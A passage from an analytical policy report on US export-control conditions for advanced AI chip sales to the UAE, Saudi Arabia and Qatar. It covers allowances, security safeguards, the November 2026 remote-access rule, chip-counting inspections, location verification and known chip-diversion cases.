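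Saudi Arabia has no official split. If Humain used its full allowance of 35,000 chips and AWS installed all 150,000 of its own, Humain would hold 19% of the total, or 9% if the 18,000 chips for xAI were not counted as Humain's. If Humain instead got all 600,000 of its planned chips, put them in the kingdom and ran them itself, its share would be 80%. Nothing published rules out either outcome. Commerce capped Humain but set no total for the country, so another Saudi buyer could apply for a separate allowance.

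### What a cap and staged release buy the supplier

A cap limits the damage if the supplier has misjudged the buyer. If Humain had turned out to be renting its chips to a Chinese laboratory, it could have misused at most 35,000 chips under the first approval. A cap also makes checking easier, since an inspector who finds 40,000 GB300s in a building with an allowance of 35,000 can identify the breach without knowing how the chips are used.

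Releasing chips in stages gives the buyer another reason to comply. Humain has approval for 35,000 chips and wants 600,000, so about 94% of the chips it hopes for still depend on Washington's goodwill, and breaking the conditions on the first batch would put them at risk. This incentive weakens with each delivery. If QAI received its 100,000 chips in four equal batches, it would lose 75,000 chips by breaking the conditions after the first batch, only 25,000 after the third, and none after the fourth, unless it wanted a new deal for newer chips.

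Staging works only if someone checks the buyer between batches and the result decides whether the next one ships. Otherwise it mostly delays the sale. Commerce has said that BIS will monitor compliance "on an ongoing basis", but it has not published what Humain or QAI must show to get more chips.

How much the supplier promises in advance also matters. Humain has an approval for 35,000 chips and no public promise of more, which gives Washington a strong position but makes it harder for the company to finance a 500 MW site. Qatar has a commitment to 300,000, so its planners and lenders know roughly what to expect. But a US official who wants to hold back the last 50,000 chips will now have to explain why the United States is breaking that commitment.

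### Comparing terms with the neighbours

The UAE's nuclear agreement entitles it to ask for any better terms that a neighbour gets. No published chip deal has such a clause, but when allowances are public, a country can still see what its neighbour got and ask for the same. Commerce gave G42 and Humain identical allowances on the same day, although Humain had not spent two years removing Chinese equipment and selling Chinese shares, as G42 had. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on U.S. Commerce Department Authorization* (Al Otaiba, 2025) presented the approval as a sign of confidence in the UAE. Equal allowances were probably the easiest to defend in both capitals.

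They stayed equal only until July 2026, when approved Emirati buyers gained access to chips without licences or a stated quantity. In November QAI, a company less than a year old, got nearly three times Humain's allowance. Saudi negotiators can now ask why a much smaller neighbour deserves more. A supplier that bargains with each buyer separately invites such demands, because each concession becomes the starting point for the next buyer. The nuclear suppliers had a simpler answer for most countries because their condition was the same for everyone. They lost some of that advantage when they exempted India, and Pakistan asked for the same exemption.

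Comparing deals can also help the supplier if it shows buyers that stricter controls lead to better access. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the UAE's upgrade partly by its commitment to effective export controls, which Saudi Arabia could copy. But BIS also cited the UAE's investments in America and its part in the recent US campaign against Iran, so Saudi Arabia cannot tell how much tighter controls alone would improve its access. Obligations are also harder to compare than chip numbers. Saudi Arabia can see that QAI may have 100,000 chips, but the public announcement does not include what Qatar agreed to in return.

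## Choosing which safeguards to require

The Commerce Department has not published the security conditions that G42, Humain and Qatar accepted, but it has written similar conditions into its regulations, in most detail in a 2024 programme for pre-approved data centres and the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025. The Gulf deals use other instruments, so these texts are only a guide to what officials ask for when they have to be precise.

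### Two official templates

BIS already ran a "validated end-user" (VEU) programme, in which it vetted a foreign company once and then let American exporters supply it without a new licence for each shipment. In autumn 2024, BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) opened the programme to data centres. A committee of officials from Commerce, State, Defense and Energy runs the programme, according to King & Spalding's *New Data Center Validated End User Program*. Applicants had to describe their customers, suppliers and security, and agree to visits by American officials. This let the committee judge a whole data centre instead of one shipment. In return, the operator could plan several years of purchases under a single approval.

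The Diffusion Rule combined security standards with numerical limits. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) summarises its three tiers. Close allies were exempt from licensing, countries such as China faced a presumption of denial, and the Gulf states were in the middle tier. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that BIS would apply a presumption of approval to exports to a middle-tier country until it had used up a fixed allocation, and would refuse them after that. The allocation was 790 million TPP (total processing performance) for 2025 to 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A government could double it by agreeing security arrangements with Washington.

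Data-centre companies could build beyond the allocation if they became VEUs. A "universal" VEU, from the United States or a close ally, needed only one approval to build almost anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries. But it had to keep at least 75% of its AI computing power in the United States and allied countries, and could put no more than 7% in any other country. A "national" VEU, which G42 might have become, could build only in approved locations. It could install up to about 5.1 billion TPP, equivalent to 320,000 H100s, in any one country by the end of 2027.

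The US has since been more generous with chip exports. Based on Nvidia's published speeds, a GB300 has a TPP of about 60,000. If QAI used its allowance of 100,000 chips on GB300s, it would have about 6 billion TPP, nearly eight times the Diffusion Rule's allocation for a country and almost a fifth more than the ceiling for a national VEU. However, the rule set its limits in computing power, while the Qatar deal limits the number of chips.

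VEUs also had to meet a list of security standards. For computer security, the baseline was FedRAMP High, a set of about 400 controls that American agencies require of cloud companies holding their most sensitive unclassified data. BIS gave companies 120 days to comply with most of the rule but a year for three paragraphs of the security list, according to BIS's *Advanced Compute Resources*. Presumably BIS expected the measures in those paragraphs to require new equipment or building work.

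The Trump administration announced on 13 May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, two days before exporters had to start complying. BIS said in July 2026 that there would be no replacement. So the rule never required any Gulf company to meet its standards, although officials may have copied some of them into licences.

### Chinese equipment and American owners

Chinese servers or network switches could give Chinese intelligence a way into a data centre, through a hidden flaw or a routine software update. G42 removed its Huawei hardware for this reason. Anyone who drafts a condition on Chinese equipment for another buyer has to decide how much equipment it should cover. For American federal contractors, Section 889 of the defence authorisation act for 2019 sets the scope. It stops agencies from contracting with companies that use telecoms equipment from Huawei or ZTE "as a substantial or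 essential component of any system".

Those words would cover a Huawei switch in a data centre's main network, but not Chinese software. They probably wouldn't cover a Chinese inverter in the power supply, which an attacker might use to shut the building down. A ban on every Chinese part would close these gaps but would be impractical, because Gulf solar farms run largely on Chinese panels and no server manufacturer could honestly promise that its products contained nothing from China. A more practical condition would cover any equipment that handles unencrypted data or can change the software on machines that do.

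Ownership or operation by a US company protects against the risk that a local operator might quietly admit a forbidden customer, or that its government might order it to. An American operator has staff and assets within reach of US courts. This is one of the most burdensome conditions for the buyer, who gives up control and some of the profit, and governments that want "sovereign" AI may object to it on principle.

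BIS's July 2026 rule for the UAE lets two Emirati AI companies receive chips without a licence, but they lose this automatic eligibility if they "fail to become U.S. companies" by April 2027 (quoted in Skadden's *BIS Liberalizes Export Licensing Rules for Shipments to the UAE*, 2026). BIS's explanation of the rule does not say what makes a company American, such as where it is registered or who holds its shares.

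American ownership of the chips does not determine who uses them. Until November 2026, an American cloud company, like any other provider, could often lawfully rent computing power to Chinese customers. The host government also still controls the land, the electricity and the police, so in a serious dispute the UAE or Saudi Arabia could seize a data centre regardless of who owned the servers.

### Guards and staff

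Physical security conditions are meant to stop people from stealing or tampering with chips. The 2024 programme aimed for "high standards for physical and cybersecurity", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export License Exception Expanded*. In practice this means fences, cameras, locked cages, logs of who enters, and a record of every chip's serial number, including those of faulty chips returned to the manufacturer.

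These measures are cheap compared with chips that cost $30,000 to $40,000 each, and they work well against ordinary thieves. Nvidia sells GB300s in racks of 72 that weigh more than a tonne, so a thief would need a lorry and probably an accomplice inside the data centre. The measures would be much less effective against the host government, whose forces may be guarding the perimeter.

Staff vetting is meant to keep out insiders who would help others misuse the chips. A system administrator can open an account for a false customer, switch off logging or copy a model without carrying anything out of the building. Existing export law covers only part of this risk. Under the "deemed export" rule, showing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national counts as exporting it to that person's country. But an administrator can run a server of advanced chips without seeing Nvidia's designs,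 so vetting administrators has to be a separate condition.

This condition is awkward in the Gulf because nearly nine in ten residents of the UAE are foreigners, and data centres there recruit engineers from all over the world. A ban on Chinese nationals would be easy to write and check, and Chavez expected the licences to include one. But it would exclude many honest people and miss anyone of another nationality who took a bribe. Background checks and a rule that no one can change critical systems alone would do more good, though they slow down routine work. Both need to cover outside suppliers' employees who log in remotely to fix faults, as well as the data centre's own staff.

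### What the war with Iran showed

None of the published conditions covers military attack, such as the Iranian attacks on Amazon's Gulf data centres in March 2026. Fences and background checks could not have prevented those attacks, because protection against missiles and drones requires air defences, thick concrete and distance from military bases. A data-centre company can pay for the concrete, but only governments can provide air defence.

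This omission matters even if the only aim is to keep chips from China. A destroyed chip is no use to anyone, but a war also makes diversion easier to hide. Staff leave, cameras lose power and American officials cannot travel to the site. When the operator returns, it may report that some of the racks were destroyed, and it may be hard to tell whether that is true. If G42 or Humain wrote off 1% of an allowance of 35,000 chips, it would be writing off 350 chips, or about five racks. As explained below, BIS now regards fewer GB300s than that as a significant amount of computing power.

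Nuclear inspectors have had a similar accounting problem on a larger scale. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, the IAEA could no longer confirm where Iran's highly enriched uranium was. Chips, however, are less dangerous than enriched uranium and easier to replace.

There is no public evidence that anyone diverted chips during the 2026 war. Still, a careful supplier could add a few inexpensive terms requiring the operator to keep a copy of its chip inventory outside the country, leave damaged racks in place until someone has checked the serial numbers, and recount everything within a fixed period. The operator would also need to know in advance where it is allowed to take chips in an emergency, because sending them to a neighbouring country for safety or handing them to another local company could need a US licence that nobody would have time to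 apply for.

War also strengthens the case for encrypting stored models and keeping the keys elsewhere, so that looters or soldiers who took the drives could not use the models.

### Protecting model weights

Model weights can be worth more to a thief than the chips that produced them. Someone who steals a leading model's weights gets the result of a huge training run without paying for it and can run the model with its safety restrictions removed. The weights of a trillion-parameter model take up only one or two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone.

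Operators can protect model weights by limiting how fast data leaves the machines that hold them. At 10 megabits per second, copying one terabyte would take more than nine days, which gives the operator time to notice. The limit is harder to apply at a data centre with millions of users, because their ordinary traffic needs far more capacity. Other measures, such as encryption and requiring two people to approve access, mostly take up engineers' time.

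The Diffusion Rule contained the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models, whose weights are not published, if training had taken at least 10^26 operations. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's summary, BIS was to let developers store the most advanced American weights abroad only under "stringent security conditions". Models weaker than the best open ones were exempt, since guarding them would achieve little when anyone could download an equally capable model.

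The rule also covered certain model weights that foreign companies produced on chips made with American technology. A large model that G42 had trained on Nvidia chips in Abu Dhabi could therefore have come under US export law, even if no American company had worked on it. This is the closest the US government has come to controlling what a Gulf developer does with its own model, although the rule restricted where copies could go and did not require the model to be safe.

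BIS never enforced its control on model weights and formally removed it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster. Any protection for American weights in the Gulf now has to come from contracts, licence conditions and the developers' own interest in preventing theft. That interest is strong for a company like OpenAI, whose business depends on keeping its models to itself, but weaker for a cloud company that only hosts them.

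### Reporting

A supplier needs reports after delivery to tell whether the buyer is keeping to the other conditions. The simplest case is the Diffusion Rule's exception for small orders. The buyer had to sign a certificate, which BIS had to receive within 30 days of the shipment, and notify BIS when it reached its annual limit. Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s, required advance notice, according to a summary on JD Supra.

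Reports like these place little burden on the buyer beyond the loss of some commercial secrecy, but they cover only quantities. A buyer could truthfully report 35,000 chips installed and none missing while renting all of them to a company that Washington had tried to exclude. The licence conditions in the G42 documents that CSIS saw were stronger because they required G42 to tell BIS about any failure to comply. That depends on G42 reporting itself, which it is more likely to do if it expects someone else to find out.

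### Remote access and customer checks

To keep Chinese companies from renting chips they cannot buy, a condition can restrict whom the operator may serve, require the operator to find out who its customers are, or both. A restriction without checks is easy to evade through a shell company.

BIS has tried several wordings for the certificates it requires. According to Hogan Lovells, one certificate under the Diffusion Rule committed the buyer not to transfer chips outside a list of favoured countries, and counted renting out computing infrastructure as a transfer. For sales to China, the January 2026 rule requires the applicant to certify that the chips are not for prohibited users or uses. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* explains that the certificate must also cover anyone with remote access to the chips.

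Customer checks cost a Gulf operator mainly in lost business. Chinese companies are obvious customers for data centres in the region because they have money and cannot easily buy the best chips at home. The checks also delay other customers, who may dislike having to disclose their owners.

An operator needs to know more than a customer's name and address. BIS's restrictions apply to a Chinese company's subsidiaries wherever they operate, as Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026) emphasises, so an operator in Riyadh that gets an order from a company in Singapore has to trace that company's ownership up to its ultimate parent. Even a perfect ownership check shows little about what the customer will do with the chips. A company with no Chinese owners could train a model and give the weights to a Chinese partner,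 or rent the chips out again to someone the operator doesn't know.

### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Before November, limits on renting to Chinese companies depended on what each Gulf operator had agreed to. The interim final rule that took effect on 19 November put a common limit into US export law. BIS (2026) announced that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the rule and directed BIS to issue it, which is unusual for an export control.

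The rule that the Bureau of Industry and Security published applies to data centres "wherever located". Anyone who knowingly sends chips to a data centre that will provide a significant volume of computing power needs a licence if the customer, or its ultimate parent company, has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country such as China. In US export law, "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable, so an exporter cannot escape the rule by avoiding questions. Press summaries of the rule differ. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes new restrictions on data centres located in countries under a US arms embargo, which would hardly matter to the Gulf.

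"Significant" means more than 12 million TPP, which is the total for 200 GB300s. That is fewer than three Nvidia racks hold, and about 0.6% of the allowance that G42 and Humain each received. At 40% of their theoretical speed, 200 GB300s would need almost 16 years to complete a training run of 10^26 operations. The threshold is therefore low enough to stop a Chinese laboratory from training a leading model at one Gulf data centre, but the laboratory could still train smaller models or run existing ones there.

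Suppose the Saudi branch of a Chinese carmaker rents 150 GB300s from Humain to develop driver-assistance software. These total 9 million TPP, so the new rule does not require a licence. If the carmaker later wants 250, or 15 million TPP, Humain has to get a licence before it provides them, even though the chips arrived long ago for another purpose. Humain would still need the licence if it moved the extra 100 chips to a second site that was "linked" to the first. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centres as ones that share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole.

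This is a sensible way to aggregate sites if the worry is training, because a large training run needs fast links between chips. It works less well if the worry is the use of finished models, because a company can easily run them across many unconnected data centres, each below the threshold.

Commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed, are exempt. BIS considers them less of a threat to national security, but the exemption will be hard to police. Recommenders and language models can run on the same chips, and an operator that respects its customers' privacy may not be able to see which one a customer is training. A Chinese social media company could rent thousands of chips for its feed and use some of them to train a language model.

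BIS will review licence applications case by case, so the rule does not ban the business outright. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. BIS also made statements about whether earlier arrangements of this kind were legal, and the law firm Morrison Foerster calls those statements contestable. The public can comment on the rule until 19 January, and the firm expects the threshold and the treatment of linked sites to be among the main subjects.

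The rule changes little about buying chips for Saudi Arabia and Qatar, whose buyers already needed licences. But cloud companies in both countries, including American ones, now need US permission to serve large Chinese customers, whatever their original licences allowed. AWS, for example, would have to apply before giving a Chinese company more than the threshold amount of computing power in its Saudi AI Zone.

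The same remote-access control now applies in all three countries, including the UAE, where approved buyers have been able to receive chips without a licence since July. According to the Federal Register notice, the July rule does not override the controls on end uses and end users in part 744 of the export regulations. BIS put the remote-access control in that part, so an approved company such as Microsoft still needs a licence for chips that will serve a large Chinese customer.

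The Gulf governments have a new reason to care about evasion. If a country tolerates it, BIS may consider import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips, or a lower status for that country in the export control system. BIS may also put the companies involved on the Entity List. A lower status would hurt the UAE most, because it has only just gained a higher one.

### What the public terms leave out

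None of the published terms requires a Gulf developer to test its models for dangerous capabilities or report AI accidents, or limits the size of the models it may train. The US–UAE and US–Saudi statements and Commerce's announcements about G42, Humain and Qatar do not mention any of these measures. When BIS decides whether to approve a company in the UAE, it considers national security and foreign policy, including whether the company is able to comply with export rules and how well it has complied in the past.

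A few terms come close to addressing dangerous models. Microsoft's agreement with G42 includes a commitment to "responsible AI" but does not define it. The agreement also reportedly bans Chinese firms from training models, and the November rule limits renting to them, but these terms restrict who may train a model, not how powerful or dangerous it may be. The duty to notify BIS in G42's licence documents applies to breaches of the licence, so it would cover a missing chip but probably not a model that helped someone design a weapon.

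The public terms guard against diversion to China. They do not guard against careless AI development in the Gulf.

An Emirati company with no Chinese customers, equipment or staff could train a model on 35,000 GB300s and release it without testing whether it can find ways into power-station computers. Even if the model turned out to be good at this, the company would have met every published condition. The model could then lead to the harms that BIS cites in the November rule, which include weapons of mass destruction and disruptive cyberattacks, just as a Chinese model might.

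The unpublished terms could be broader, but the officials and members of Congress who publicly debated these deals focused on China, with some concern about Russia, surveillance and human rights. The US government would have had good reason to announce any promise it had secured about dangerous models, because critics had complained for two years that the terms were too weak.

Such a condition would not be especially hard to write. A licence could require the buyer to notify BIS before any training run above 10^26 operations, test whether the model can help with biological weapons or cyberattacks before releasing it, and report serious accidents within a few days. The notification requirement would need some way to check compliance, and the testing requirement would need agreement on which tests to use and what result should stop a release. Experts still disagree about testing, which is a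 reason to start with notification and accident reports.

Gulf governments could fairly object that the United States has no federal law imposing these duties on its own developers. Nuclear suppliers faced a similar complaint, because the five recognised nuclear-weapon states expected other countries to put all their nuclear material under inspection without accepting the same obligation themselves. Most buyers agreed anyway, though India cited this inequality for decades as its reason for refusing.

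## Checking that the conditions are kept

To check whether a buyer such as Humain is keeping its conditions, American officials must find out whether the chips are still in the data centre, who is using them, and what for. An inspector with a list of serial numbers can check that the chips are there. Finding out who is using them and why is much harder, because a customer can use them remotely from another continent, leaving nothing for an inspector to see in the building.

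### Counting the chips

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) checks on exports mainly through export control officers, its own agents posted to American embassies and consulates. Its *Export Control Officer (ECO) Program* page lists eleven posts, and only the one in Dubai is in the Gulf. Before BIS decides on a licence, an officer can visit the would-be buyer to see whether the company is genuine. After delivery, an officer can carry out a post-shipment verification, a visit to confirm that the goods arrived and that the buyer is using them lawfully. The officers have no police powers abroad, so they can visit only if the company and its government agree.

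The Dubai office has a lot to cover. It is responsible for the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Qatar, Kuwait, Bahrain, Oman and Djibouti, according to an archived Bureau of Industry and Security page (2020), so one office probably deals with every Gulf buyer of American chips. It has to watch all controlled American goods, not only chips, and the International Trade Administration's *United Arab Emirates Country Commercial Guide* describes Dubai's re-export trade as "thriving".

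BIS has been adding export control officers. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress in June 2025 that he had 12 and wanted 30, according to Axios' *BIS head defends budget hike request* (2025). A House bill from that year put the number at 11, according to Congress.wiki's summary. By July 2026, BIS had 25 enforcement officials abroad, according to Kessler's *FY27 BIS Budget* (2026), which asked for money to raise the number to 65. The 25 may include other staff, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS looks to significantly expand enforcement in FY 2027* describes the 40 extra posts as export control officers. The number of officers has therefore probably doubled in a year, and Dubai may now have more than one.

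The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in the 2025 fiscal year, all but 54 of them after shipment, according to its *Annual Report to Congress*. Export control officers did about 88% of the checks, or roughly 140 per officer, which is nearly three a week. If the Dubai officer had to visit ten large data centres four times a year, those 40 visits would make up more than a quarter of an officer's usual yearly checks, and each would probably take longer than confirming that a factory still has the machine tool it was sent.

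An officer does not have to look at every chip, though. Suppose Humain has installed its full allowance of 35,000 GB300s and 1% of them, or 350, have disappeared. The officer picks serial numbers at random from the delivery records and asks to see those chips. Each pick has a 99% chance of landing on a chip that is still there, so the chance that all 300 picks do is 0.99^300, or about 5%. A random check of 300 serial numbers therefore has about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing chip. At five minutes per chip, the check would take 25 hours.

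The size of the data centre makes almost no difference to this calculation. If 1% of Qatar's 300,000 chips went missing, 300 picks would again be enough, although the missing 1% would now be 3,000 chips. Smaller losses require more checks. An officer would need to check about 520 of Humain's 35,000 chips to have a 95% chance of noticing that 200 (the threshold in the November remote-access rule) were missing, and about 2,900 to have the same chance of noticing that 35 were missing.

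The officer should take serial numbers from the exporter's records and choose which ones to check only on arrival. An operator that supplied the list could leave off missing chips, and one that knew the sample in advance could make sure those chips were in place. Reading each chip's identity electronically is also better than trusting a label, which someone could move to another machine. A missing chip does not prove smuggling, because operators return faulty chips to the manufacturer, but the operator should have a record of the return.

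Even a perfect count of the chips cannot detect remote use. If Humain rented all 35,000 chips to a Chinese laboratory for five weeks, long enough to train a model on the scale of the largest of 2025, an officer who counted them before, during or after the rental would find every one. An officer who visited during the rental could see that the chips were in use, but not who was using them.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

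Between visits, a chip could report its own location. Nvidia is building software that estimates a chip's location from the time it takes to exchange messages with Nvidia's servers. An Nvidia official said the estimate would be about as precise as those of other internet-based services, according to *Nvidia builds location verification tech that could help fight chip smuggling*, a Reuters story in The Standard. The software will work first on Blackwell chips, which are better than earlier models at "attestation", or proving their identity and what software they are running.

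The method relies on the speed of light, which is about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre. If a server in Abu Dhabi gets a chip's answer within 10 milliseconds of sending a request, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away and cannot be in China. The owner can delay the answer but not speed it up, so a chip can appear further away than it is but never closer. The chip also has to sign its answer with a secret key that never leaves it, so that another machine near the server cannot answer in its place.

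A smuggled chip could stop responding. The missing response would still be useful evidence if the operator had to explain it, but Nvidia's service doesn't require an explanation. Nvidia describes the service as "opt-in" and "customer-installed", so it suits operators who want to keep track of their own machines but does little to check on operators who might cheat, unless a licence makes the software compulsory.

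Hussain (2026) proposes something similar for the UAE in *U.S.-UAE AI Cooperation*, a report for the New Lines Institute. The US–UAE framework would include chip trackers, the UAE would report on the state of each shipment, and the size of later shipments would depend on compliance. Hussain cites a Reuters report from August 2025 that US authorities had hidden trackers in some chip shipments. Hidden trackers can expose a diversion on the way to the buyer, but they are unlikely to be much use two years after the chips are installed.

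Congress may make some form of checking compulsory. The Chip Security Act, which Senator Tom Cotton and Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025, would give the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for advanced chips sent abroad. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably whether a chip had been illegally diverted. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version by voice vote on 26 March 2026, according to *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Law, 2026). By July the act was one of three chip bills in a planned amendment to the Senate's annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). Negotiations were continuing in mid-November, with the final text expected in December.

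The act may turn out weaker than its name suggests. Commerce could choose between inspections, location signals and company attestations, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review. An attestation is a company's statement about its own chips, so Commerce could comply with the law and still rely on the operator's word.

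Rehman (2026), a blogger who disclaims any legal expertise, points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the House text requires only "periodic" audits, not random or short-notice ones. The criticism is fair because an operator that knew an inspector was coming could shut down a forbidden customer's work in minutes, even though moving racks that weigh more than a tonne takes planning.

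The chip industry questions whether the technology is ready. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor of the act, says Nvidia's representatives told him privately that they could meet them. Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to questions about his account. The two positions are closer than they look, because Nvidia's own software shows that a chip can report a rough location when its owner cooperates, but the act would also need the check to work when the owner does not.

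The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* warns that compulsory location checks could give attackers a new way into the systems that the chips run. The seriousness of this risk depends on the design, because an attacker could do much less with software that only answers a timing message than with software that can also change settings or switch the chip off. Nvidia plans to publish the source code of the part that customers install, which would let customers look for weaknesses.

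### What G42 records about its users

G42 has said more than any other Gulf buyer about how it would show who is using its chips. It keeps advanced American chips in what it calls a Regulated Technology Environment, which it developed with guidance from the US and UAE governments. G42 says it controls who can enter the building and log in, screens staff, keeps regulated work separate from other work, and continuously monitors and logs activity. Its controls are aligned with NIST SP 800-53, the US government's general catalogue of security measures.

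The State Department called the environment "already operational" in its statement on the March 2026 meeting of the US–UAE working group, Bloomberg reported. These measures are sensible, but most are what any careful operator of a sensitive data centre would have. G42 also owns the logs, so an American official would have to ask for them.

The "common operating picture" is supposed to fix this by giving Americans a continuous view of where the chips are, who controls them and whether their use is authorised. Accounts of its progress differ, but it is probably at the pilot stage. G42 announced only an "intent" to develop it, and the State Department said in spring 2026 that G42 and its US partners were "exploring" it. The UAE Embassy in Washington says that G42 is piloting the system, but describes its features in the present tense, as though it already tracked every token and piece of work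 on the cluster. (A token is the unit of text, often a short word or part of a longer one, that a language model reads and writes.)

It is also unclear who would see the monitoring data. The embassy promises "real-time, verifiable visibility" to "US partners", which could mean BIS or companies such as Microsoft. G42 refers to "structured engagement channels" with regulators, which might be a live feed or a monthly meeting. Neither explains what tracking a token involves. Counting each customer's tokens would reveal how much the customer used the chips, while storing them would also reveal what the customer wrote, which few governments or banks would want to share with American officials.

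#### What cryptography can prove

A system like this could use two well-understood techniques. One is the signed statement described above, in which a chip uses its secret key to prove which chip it is and what software it has loaded. The other is a log that nobody can change undetected. The software computes a short fingerprint of each entry, called a hash, and includes it in the next entry, so changing an old entry would invalidate every later hash. If G42 sent BIS the latest hash every hour, it could not later change the previous week's entries without BIS noticing. The developers of one such system say in the talk *Verifiable Compute & Building Trust in Agentic Supply Chains* that it can verify what data and code went into a piece of AI work, where it ran and who ran it.

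The records could identify the account that used the chips, but not who owns the customer behind it. If a company registered in Singapore rented 150 chips from Core42, G42's cloud subsidiary, the records could prove that those chips were in the UAE on a given day, that the company's account ran a particular program on them, and that nobody had altered the entry since. Core42 would have relied on the customer's documents and its own research to find out who owned the company. If it had missed a Chinese parent company, the system would record a forbidden customer as an authorised one.

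A log can also be accurate but incomplete, because machines that are not connected to the system do not appear in it. BIS can check for this by comparing the log with the count of serial numbers. If the exporter delivered 35,000 chips and only 34,000 ever appear in the log, BIS can ask to see the rest. It can also check electricity use. At about 2 kW per chip, 1,000 unlogged chips would draw around 2 MW at full load, which a meter outside G42's control would pick up.

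The hardest thing to establish is what the chips are used for. If a customer agrees to run only a program that an inspector has approved, a signed statement can show that it did. But most customers write their own code and want to keep it secret, so an operator has to infer its purpose from how the chips behave. A large training run keeps thousands of chips busy for weeks and makes them exchange data constantly, whereas the load on chips that answer users' questions rises and falls over the day. This difference is probably enough to identify most large training runs. It would help much less in telling a language model from a recommender system, which the November 2026 rule on remote access exempts, and it would not show whether the finished model was dangerous.

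#### A voluntary scheme

Washington did not demand the common operating picture, according to Jacob Helberg of the State Department. "It's a voluntary framework. It's incredibly positive," he said, in remarks that the UAE Embassy reproduces. G42 has a strong reason to keep the system running while it wants more chips. But if no licence requires it, G42 could switch it off or share less without breaking any rule.

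Nobody has published an independent assessment of the Regulated Technology Environment or the common operating picture. The praise for them comes from the two governments and G42. The CSIS researchers who had doubts about G42's controls visited in late 2024, before the common operating picture existed. BTW Media's *G42 and the Proof Burden of Sovereign AI Workloads*, a commentary written for G42's customers, argues that an assessor would want to see evidence such as the list of administrators, the service logs and the record of who holds the encryption keys. The assessor should also try to run an unauthorised job and see whether anyone in Washington finds out.

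### Diversion elsewhere

The known cases of diversion are large. In March 2026 American prosecutors charged three people, including a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, with conspiring to illegally export $2.5 billion worth of servers to China through companies in South-East Asia. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which helped lead the investigation, calls it the largest semiconductor smuggling case ever. The charges are allegations. At $30,000 to $40,000 per chip, $2.5 billion would buy some 60,000 to 80,000 chips, or somewhat fewer after accounting for the cost of the rest of each server. Even the lower number is probably more than the allowance that Washington gave Humain.

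American policymakers are scrutinizing Megaspeed, a very large buyer of Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and says that some of the chips may have gone to China, a claim no court has tested.

The largest estimate covers chips sold without a licence to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia, rather than smuggling in the usual sense. Some exporters apparently believed these sales needed no licence until BIS confirmed in May 2026 that they did. *The U.S. is closing a loophole* (Tolomia, 2026) relays Reuters reporting in which a source in the chip supply chain put the number of chips sold this way, over about a year, in the hundreds of thousands. The estimate comes from one unnamed person, so it deserves some caution. BIS did not tell data centres to stop using the chips, and Nvidia said BIS had already informed it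 of the requirement by letter.

An anonymous paper about the gap was circulating in Washington shortly before BIS issued that guidance. Megaspeed became widely known through the press, and the Super Micro case through an indictment. Nothing public suggests that a routine count at a data centre exposed any of the three. Congress seems to have concluded that insiders matter, because in May 2026 the Senate passed the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which would reward whistleblowers (Office of Senator Warner, 2026), though the House had yet to act on it. Rewards could be especially useful against remote use, since a data centre's own staff may be the only people who notice that a customer is not who it claims to be. But a foreign engineer whose right to live in the UAE depends on an employer would take a big risk by reporting that employer.

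No public prosecution or official finding involves chips sold under the Gulf deals. The report that G42 passed technology to Huawei concerned earlier events and mentioned software, not chips. The November 2026 rule brought five countries under chip licensing because of a "higher-than-normal risk" of diversion. All five are outside the Gulf, but Gulf buyers already needed licences, so the rule is weak evidence about the risk of diversion there.

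The clean record is mildly encouraging but short. The first chips the UAE announced under the framework arrived in May 2026, and Humain's new cloud services opened around the end of August. A buyer hoping for several hundred thousand more chips also has a strong incentive to comply with the conditions on the first few thousand.

### Doubts about BIS

Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that "our enforcement resources are spread too thin" and that his officials had more cases and leads than they could handle. The budget he defended would expand the enforcement unit from 299 posts to 669 and raise its funding from $122 million to $301 million. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, supported the increase in a letter that also asked for better technology at BIS. The group argued that smugglers had moved billions of dollars' worth of chips to China, often through places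 with little capacity to enforce the rules.

Exporters complain about how BIS handles licences. According to Bloomberg reporting in Transport Topics' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department*, licences were taking several months and the number that BIS processed fell by about a quarter in 2025. BIS's annual report is more favourable, with about 30,500 applications processed in 2025 in an average of 62 days, against a legal benchmark of 90. Both accounts may be accurate, because an average across all products can hide long waits for chips. If officials are struggling to keep up with applications, they will have less time to study what approved buyers report.

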